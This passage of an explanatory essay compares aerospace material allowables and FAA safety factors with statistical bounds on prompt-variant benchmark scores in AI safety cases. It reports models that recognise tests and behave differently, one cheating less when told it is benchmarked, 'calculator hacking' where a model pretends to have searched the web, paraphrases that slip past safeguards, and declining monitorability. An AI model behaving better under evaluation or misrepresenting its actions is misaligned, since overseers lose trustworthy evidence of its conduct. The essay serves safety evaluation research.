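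Castillo notes that the adjustment can be overly cautious with so few batches. The composites handbook, which sets the statistical rules for materials like this, requires at least five batches to use this adjustment, so the report calls the adjusted figures estimates and doesn't recommend them for design. For upright coupons, it recommends a B-basis value at 21 °C and at 121 °C but none for the cold or damp conditions. All its A-basis figures are also estimates, because a full A-basis value requires at least 55 coupons from five batches.

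Even a material that passes the batch test may look too consistent at first. Manufacturers usually make the qualification material within two or three weeks, and supposedly separate batches may share ingredients. The handbook corrects for this by raising the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$CV^*=\begin{cases}6\%&\text{if }CV<4\%\\ CV/2+4\%&\text{if }4\%\le CV<8\%\\ CV&\text{if }CV\ge8\%.\end{cases}$$

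The alloy's coefficient of variation is 15/500, or 3%. If it were a composite, the analyst would double this to 6%, and the B-basis value would fall from 473 to 447 MPa. The manufacturer can use the measured scatter again after producing and testing about 8 to 15 batches.

The correction can also make differences between batches no longer significant, because it assumes more scatter. This happened for the upright coupons at 121 °C, and Castillo recommends a B-basis value of 35.8 MPa. The batch adjustment gives 34.2 MPa from the same data, so the choice between two approved methods changes the B-basis value.

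### Keeping the material the same

A basis value describes the material that a particular process produces. If the process changes, the old coupons may no longer represent the material. The regulation therefore requires tests of "material meeting approved specifications", and the FAA's 2003 guidance on the rule adds that the coupons should come from the normal production process, not a special laboratory batch.

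*Stratasys Inc. Antero(R) 840CN03TM Resin* (Lovingfoss, 2026) sets out the specification for the printed polymer. The specification names the type of extruder and the plant, bans recycled resin, and requires every canister to have a serial number that links it to a lot of raw resin. The manufacturer can't change the formula, the raw materials, the basic production method or the plant without notifying the body that oversees the specification, and major changes need that body's approval.

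Buyers and manufacturers also reject material that tests too low. If a lot is too damp, the manufacturer dries it and tests it again. If a canister fails any other test, the manufacturer tests two more, and if either fails, it keeps testing canisters until four in a row pass. Material that doesn't meet the specification can't go into aerospace orders. Castillo calculates limits for later samples of five upright coupons at room temperature. The five must average at least 46.9 MPa, and none may break below 35.2 MPa. Material as good as the original would fail each of these checks about 1% of the time.

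In the metals handbook, the A-basis value is the lower of the specification minimum and the calculated 99% bound. If the alloy's specification minimum were 450 MPa, its A-basis value would be 450 MPa, even though the calculated bound is 454 MPa, because a supplier could deliver metal at 451 MPa without breaking the contract.

Controlling the manufacturing process can reduce the scatter itself. Lovingfoss, Tomblin and colleagues (2025), in *Polymer Based Additive Manufactured Qualification Guidelines*, report that an earlier printed plastic had very high scatter in its first test programme, partly because build quality varied between printers. After the team worked with the manufacturer on this and tightened controls, the coefficient of variation fell to 3–5% for most properties, and tests five years later found no drift.

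Workshops that follow the same specification can still produce material of different strength. In interim results for the newer plastic, coupons printed on edge averaged about 97 MPa at two sites, while two print runs at a third site averaged 88 and 89 MPa. These averages don't show whether the printers, the batches of plastic or something else caused the gap.

A company that didn't take part in the original tests therefore can't use the published values until it shows, in a smaller set of tests, that it can reproduce the original properties. The FAA's *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, a draft policy, takes the same approach to 3D-printed metals, because their strength can differ even between two machines of the same model. For well-understood metals in standard forms such as plates and sheets, the FAA accepts the handbook values without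 further proof. Changes after approval can also require new tests. When the printer's software changes, Lovingfoss and colleagues compare the printing patterns from the old and new versions, and they test new coupons if the difference could affect strength.

Finally, engineers have to test the coupons in the conditions that the aircraft will meet. The plastic's average strength on edge was 119 MPa at −71 °C, 93 MPa at 21 °C and 51 MPa at 121 °C, so a basis value from room-temperature tests would be dangerously high for a hot part. Under the FAA's guidance, tests should cover the extremes of temperature and moisture within the aircraft's operating limits. For a control surface, the highest temperature may include the effects of direct sunlight and heat from a black runway as well as hot air.

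The regulation also allows a manufacturer to use a higher design value than the population statistics support if it tests a specimen of each item before use and confirms that the item is strong enough. This is called premium selection.

### From the design value to the part

The 454 MPa figure is for plain material. The FAA's draft policy calls such a figure a material allowable, and uses "design value" for the strength after adjusting for features such as holes, notches and surface finish. Suppose the part is a smooth metal link that needs no adjustment, and that no other part could take over its load.

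Engineers next need the limit load, the highest load they expect in service, which might be 100 kilonewtons for this link. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2010) sets a factor of 1.5, which is still in force, so the link has to hold an ultimate load of 150 kilonewtons without failing. With a cross-section of 350 mm², the stress would be

$$\frac{150{,}000\text{ N}}{350\text{ mm}^2}\approx429\text{ MPa},$$

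which is below 454, so the link passes. The smallest acceptable cross-section would be about 330 mm², or 317 mm² if other members could take over and the B-basis value applied. An engineer who used the average strength of 500 MPa would need only 300 mm², but about half of those links would break at the ultimate load.

The 1% of material below the A-basis value is not a failure rate. A link from that 1% could still easily hold the limit load, which produces a stress of only 286 MPa, more than 14 standard deviations below the mean strength. To check a design against the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would need to know the loads and stresses as well as the fact that 99% of the material exceeds 454 MPa.

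An error in either could matter more than the scatter. If the real stress in the link were 20% higher than the calculation predicted, it would reach 514 MPa at the ultimate load, and a link of average strength would break. Testing thousands more coupons would not reveal this error. The link would still hold the limit load, where the stress would be 343 MPa, because the safety factor leaves room for an error of this size.

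Engineers therefore have to check the loads and the stress calculation separately. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to validate their load calculations with in-flight measurements, unless they can show that their calculation method is reliable. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) calls for an assessment of the loads on the aircraft, the internal stresses they cause and the material design values together. For complex modern structures, it treats computer models and engineering formulas as reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

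A manufacturer can also show that a part is strong enough by testing alone, but the part it tests may be stronger than most. If a single metal member carries the flight loads, the manufacturer can allow for this by raising the test loads by 15%. That increase would be more than enough for the alloy, since an average piece is only about 10% stronger than the A-basis value.

When the results of a full-scale test differ from the calculation, the FAA expects engineers to find out why, even if the structure held the ultimate load. They may have to correct the model, redesign the part or run more tests.

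## Whether prompt statistics can play the same part in a safety case

Suppose a tester runs a benchmark with 30 prompt variants and gets a mean score of 85% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The tolerance factors that engineers use for 30 coupons, 1.78 and 3.06, give lower bounds for the scores too:

$$85-1.78\times2\approx81.4,\qquad 85-3.06\times2\approx78.9.$$

The tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the variants in the population would score 81.4% or more. At the same confidence, at least 99% would score 78.9% or more. Both statements assume that the 30 variants are independent draws from the population and that the scores follow a bell curve. Without the bell-curve assumption, the lowest of the 30 scores would serve as the 90% bound, and a 99% bound would require 299 variants.

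Dependence between the variants can be a bigger problem. Suppose the 30 variants are six rewrites of each of five seed prompts, and all the rewrites of a seed get the same score. The tester then has five independent results instead of 30. If those five have the same mean and standard deviation as the 30 scores, the factors rise to 3.41 and 5.74, and the bounds fall to 78.2% and 73.5%.

Both bounds describe total scores, which omit most of the information a safety claim needs. On 1,000 items, a score of 78.9% means 211 wrong answers, which could be harmless mistakes or dangerous instructions. If ten of the items are dangerous requests and one wording makes the model comply with all ten, the score drops by one percentage point, or half a standard deviation. The bound also sets no limit on the worst 1% of variants, one of which could score 20%. Even if every variant scores exactly 85%, a user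 who sends one question faces a 15% chance of a wrong answer on average.

### What the comparison assumes

An engineer who designs a metal link around 454 MPa relies on much more than 30 coupons. A developer who wants to use 78.9% in the same way needs seven premises:

1. The tester can say which prompts make up the population, and that population stays the same after the test.
2. The sample resembles the prompts that people will send.
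3. Similar prompts lead to similar results, or the tester has another way to learn about rare bad ones.
4. A validated model connects the score to harm.
5. Nobody picks the worst prompt on purpose.
6. The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
7. The result still holds after the developer updates the model.

Some claims need only a few of these, so it is worth testing them separately.

### A population that stays the same

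The FAA's draft policy on metals defines a material allowable as a property calculated from the data of "a stable process". A specification defines the alloy before anyone tests it, and buyers reject lots that fall outside it, but users don't write their prompts to a specification.

A tester can still define a population of prompts. In Lumos, a language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed for this purpose, the programmer gives each scenario a weight and the program draws prompts accordingly. A company can also control what reaches its model by fixing the template or by installing software that rejects documents that are too long or in the wrong language, much as a buyer rejects a weak lot of metal. The claim then covers only the inputs that the company has defined.

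The developer of a public chatbot has to find out how stable the population of prompts is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of a typical kind varied more during one model's lifetime than it changed between that model and the next, but for the kinds that varied most, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions during their lifetimes, so changes in what users wrote may explain only part of the drift over that time. Still, new applications, world events and the seasons all affect what people send, so a bound calculated from spring prompts may not hold in the autumn.

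### A sample that resembles use

Paraphrases written by a language model are tidier than users' messages, so a narrow spread across them may be a poor guide to real use. Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from real conversations:

1. They pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model and keep everything up to that point.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
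3. A grader model checks each response for every kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
4. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12. Using a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before gave the correct direction for 7.

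For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than the much simpler forecast that the model would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The sample left out business customers, outside software that calls the model, and conversations with attached files.

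OpenAI acknowledges that evaluators outside the labs generally can't get this kind of evidence, because the conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the results were still informative, though the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Real messages differ in wording, topic, length and tone all at once, so a developer who can sample them doesn't need a separate bound over paraphrases to estimate how often the model fails. Paraphrase statistics are more useful to outsiders and to developers whose product has no users yet.

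### Similar prompts and rare failures

The FAA accepts handbook values for ordinary metals partly because engineers understand how processing affects the metal. Researchers have no comparable understanding of how a model's responses to similar prompts are related. Small format changes had unpredictable effects in the tests by Sclar and colleagues, and an ordinary rewrite could make a harmful response from Phi-4 far more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues regard isolated failures as inevitable among so many possible inputs, so they bound the probability of failure rather than try to prove that no failures exist.

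A bound based on counting doesn't rely on the assumption that similar prompts give similar results. If 299 random prompts all pass, the 1% bound on the failure rate is valid however much the results vary between similar prompts. That assumption matters only when a developer wants to claim more than the sample can show, as is usually necessary in a safety case for severe harm.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest including more of the conversations that look risky and then correcting for the bias, which works if someone can tell which conversations are risky. This method won't help if a new model can use a tool that the old one lacked and no old conversation leads the new model to misuse it.

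### From a score to harm

An engineer can divide a load by the area it acts on and compare the stress with the strength of the metal. A benchmark score has no corresponding load to compare it with, so nobody can say whether 78.9% is high enough for a given product without knowing how wrong answers lead to harm there.

One way around this is to measure harmful events directly. Williams and colleagues express their forecasts as events per 100,000 responses, so a developer can multiply them by expected traffic to estimate the number of events. Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI reports that its staff turned observed failures of a long-running model into tests, and that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. The company thinks such tests should also match the length of real tasks, because an agent can cause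 harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

The errors are still large by engineering standards. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a product with 10 million responses a day, that would mean 3,520 cases a day instead of the forecast 170. The safety factor of 1.5 used for aircraft structures would not cover even errors by a factor of two to five.

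Williams and colleagues then looked for the cause of the errors, as the FAA expects of engineers whose test disagrees with their calculation. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own period of use, so a change in users' prompts could not explain any remaining error. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggested that differences between the simulation and the live system caused them. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

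Even an accurate rate is not enough to estimate harm. A false impression that the model has searched the web may do no harm to one reader but mislead another about a medicine. The rate also depends on the graders. To detect deception, they often rely on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and later models may write less of it or leave signs of deception out of it.

### People who look for the worst prompt

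The 99% bound allows 1% of variants to be arbitrarily bad. An attacker who tries variants at random has a 95% chance of finding one of these within 299 attempts, the same number that a tester needs to establish the bound by counting. Attackers who learn from each refusal will usually need fewer. Ordinary users also select prompts, because they often rephrase a question when they don't get the answer they wanted.

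A developer can make it harder for an attacker to find a prompt that causes a failure by limiting the number of attempts. The developer can also write a second population of prompts, consisting of attacks, and bound the failure rate on it, but that bound covers only the kinds of attack the tester thought of. A certificate for a voting system covers every input within a certain number of word changes from the original, but for a typical request that number is a few at most.

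Strength statistics don't protect an aircraft from sabotage either, so aviation handles that threat with security measures. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically made safety cases and security cases separately, and that moving methods from one to the other has been difficult. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists adversarial auditing as a separate kind of evidence, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. The comparison with metal can still hold if the claim covers only accidental failures, but that leaves out much of the risk for a system that anyone can attack.

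### Tests that the model recognises

A material test coupon breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is measuring, but a language model can often tell that it is being tested. OpenAI, in joint work with Apollo Research, says that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The effect isn't always the feared one, in which models behave better in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose changed the results substantially, improving them if the stated purpose was right and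 worsening them if it was wrong.

A newer model may react differently. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a test could make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is.

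Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Its auditors look inside the model for signs that it represents a situation as a test and that this affects a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the measure's threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without them, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

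This is a problem for prompt statistics because rewording a test question usually leaves it looking like a test question. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. In each of six groups of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The signs mentioned in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Thirty paraphrases would share those signs, so their scores could agree closely and all misrepresent how the model behaves in real use, just as 30 rewrites can share the flaw of one seed prompt. If some paraphrases look more like a test than others, part of the measured sensitivity to wording could be a reaction to being tested.

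Tests built from real conversations largely avoid this. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that use tools, because the simulated tools have to respond convincingly. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

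A tester without access to real conversations can at least vary how much the prompts look like tests, and report that effect separately from the effect of wording.

### A new version as a new batch

Engineers expect batches to differ, so they test several to get a basis value that covers future batches. A developer could try to treat model versions the same way. Suppose five successive versions score 85%, 83%, 88%, 84% and 80%, with a mean of 84% and a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Using the factors for five results, the lower bound would be about 74% for 90% of future versions and 67% for 99% of them.

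Even these low bounds hold only if the next version comes from the same process. Two batches of an alloy share a recipe, a plant and a specification, but a developer usually releases a new version of a model because something has changed, such as the training data, the training method or the model size. In the FAA's terms, these are key process variables, and a change in any of them may call for new tests. A new version is therefore more like a new alloy than a new batch of the old one.

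Prompt statistics can change from one model version to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no statistic on its predecessor could have included it. The two Fable versions also reacted very differently to the same added line, at least in peralice's task.

Earlier versions still provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from experience with the company's earlier models that its current ones are unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that show up across many situations). This is one of four arguments for the claim, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

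A developer can run the same prompts on a new version in hours, whereas breaking hundreds of new coupons takes months. The sensible reply to the objection is therefore to give every result an expiry date, keep the version fixed in the meantime, and repeat the test before switching. Prompt statistics would then stay valid for a much shorter time than strength statistics. The FAA, for example, lets companies repair or modify approved aircraft using values from older editions of the metals handbook, as long as no safety problem has come to light.

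The aviation industry is also cautious about unfamiliar processes. In 2024 the metals handbook gained a second volume for 3D-printed metals and other unconventional materials, and its first edition contained no strength values.

### Confidence in the argument

The "95% confidence" in a tolerance bound accounts only for chance in which 30 variants the tester picked. It isn't 95% confidence that the system is safe, or even that the seven premises are true.

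*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a claim and confidence in it with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% record indicates how far to trust the prediction. A safety claim can itself contain a probability, such as a 1% chance of serious damage, and the argument for the claim has a separate chance of being wrong. A developer can often raise confidence in the argument by making a weaker claim.

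Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. Its central concept is the defeater, a specific reason why the argument might fail. The people making the case look for defeaters, invite outsiders to find more, and then resolve them by changing the system or the argument. Some doubt usually remains, and the people making the case have to explain why it is acceptable.

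They applied the method to part of a case that a model can't help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true, so 95% confidence in all seven required about 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the confidences gives $0.993^7\approx0.952$, and adding up the doubts gives $7\times0.7\%=4.9\%$.

The comparison with metal also has seven premises. If each were given a generous 90% probability, multiplying them would leave 48% confidence in the conclusion. Adding up the doubts instead would leave 30%, and is safer because it doesn't assume that the premises fail independently. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has a good way to put a probability on most of the premises. Barrett and colleagues also found such estimates difficult, and propose asking several language models to act as a panel of experts. The panel's answers could vary with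 the wording of the questions, so it would need the same checks as any other LLM judge.

Several arguments for the same claim might make it easier to be confident in it. Two independent arguments that each had a 10% chance of failing would both fail only 1% of the time. But arguments about AI models may share a weakness. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current one could mislead in the same way. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its report, so the report's four arguments may be less independent than they look.

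### Three uses for the same numbers

Prompt statistics can serve as direct evidence for a clearly limited claim. The results from the 30 variants support the claim that, with 95% confidence, this version scores at least 81.4% with at least 90% of the variants that this procedure produces. This claim depends on a defined population, independent draws, correct marking and a reasonable assumption about the shape of the distribution. It doesn't need a theory of harm because it isn't about harm. Barrett and colleagues report that developers of Assurance 2.0 recommend including any probability a case is meant to establish inside the argument, with its own justification, and a bound like this one is suited to that.

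Prompt statistics can also show that a measurement is sound. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks because it solves only 4% of a set of hacking tasks. If 30 wordings average 4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the upper bound for 99% of wordings is 4 + 3.06 × 0.8, or about 6.4%. Scores this close to zero may not follow a bell curve, so a careful tester would run more wordings and look at the highest score. A low bound or a low maximum makes it less likely that an unlucky template caused the 4% score. Other evidence has to show that the tasks resemble real attacks and that a skilled person with better tools couldn't get better performance from the model.

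The third use is as a defeater. If a developer claims that a safeguard blocks requests for a certain poison, one paraphrase that gets through is a reason to doubt the claim. It doesn't matter how the tester found the paraphrase or how common it is, and most of the seven premises are irrelevant. The tester only has to confirm that the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original request, that the response is harmful, and that the failure happens again when they rerun the prompt. The developer can then repair the safeguard, narrow the claim, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

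Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much they affect confidence and the logic of the case, how likely the doubt is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. Testing reworded prompts takes little work and often reveals a problem, so it belongs near the start.

Developers should also measure prompt variation early in the system's development. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI that developers assemble just before release and that rest mainly on tests having found nothing wrong. In other industries, the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. On this view, finding that a safeguard depends on wording is a reason to change the training while that is still possible. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that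 confirms a decision already made. Developers could easily use a precise-looking tolerance bound in this way.

### A document classifier and a general assistant

A safety case covers a given application in a given environment, so the same model can need very different evidence in two products. For example, an insurer might use a language model to find letters reporting an injury and move them to the front of the queue. The prompt template never changes, staff still read every letter eventually, and the main danger is that an urgent letter has to wait.

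Only one template is in use here, so the spread across templates is no longer part of the risk, and the population to sample is the letters. Suppose staff collect 3,000 injury letters at random from the past year's post and the system flags all of them. With 95% confidence, it misses at most about one such letter in 1,000. If the company receives 2,000 injury letters a year, that is up to two delayed letters, a harm the company can understand and plan for. Most of the work is in finding the letters. If one letter in 20 reports an injury, staff would have to read about 60,000 to collect the 3,000.

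Before the launch, statistics over template variants still help the insurer avoid choosing a template that works only by luck. If someone later changes a word in the template, the insurer should treat the process as changed and run the 3,000 letters again.

The same model could also power a general assistant that anyone can use for anything:

| What the claim needs | Injury-letter classifier | General assistant |
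|---|---|---|
| A stable population | Letters to one company, checked each month for new types | Any request, with new uses appearing all the time |
| A representative sample | A random sample of past letters | Past conversations, which outsiders can't see and which may not include new uses |
| Knowledge of rare failures | A miss rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable | Some failures could be severe even at one in 10 million |
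| A link to harm | A missed letter waits longer | Depends on the request and on what the user does next |
| No search for bad inputs | Few people gain from hiding an injury report, though some may fake urgency | Attackers and ordinary users try many wordings |
| The same behaviour in tests | The test uses real letters in the real template | The model recognises most traditional tests |
| Validity after an update | Keep the version fixed and rerun the letters before switching | Retest a much larger system with every release |

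The comparison with metal works fairly well for the classifier, and most of the safety argument can rest on a statistical bound. The insurer controls the process, can sample the real inputs, and can tolerate the failure rate that the sample can establish.

For the assistant, a bound can support narrower claims. A developer can forecast how often common kinds of misbehaviour will occur, give a range based on past forecasting errors, and check the forecast after release. Paraphrase tests can show that a low score on a hacking test isn't due to the prompt's particular wording, and can expose safeguards that fail when someone rephrases a request. None of this establishes that a rare catastrophic failure won't happen, so the safety case also needs other measures, such as limits on what the model can access and monitors that can stop it.

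OpenAI took this route when incidents led it to pause the internal use of its long-running model. It rebuilt the safeguards in several layers and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening in the newest models, some faster than expected. So if a developer relies on monitors to cover what prompt statistics can't, it also has to retest the monitors with each new model.
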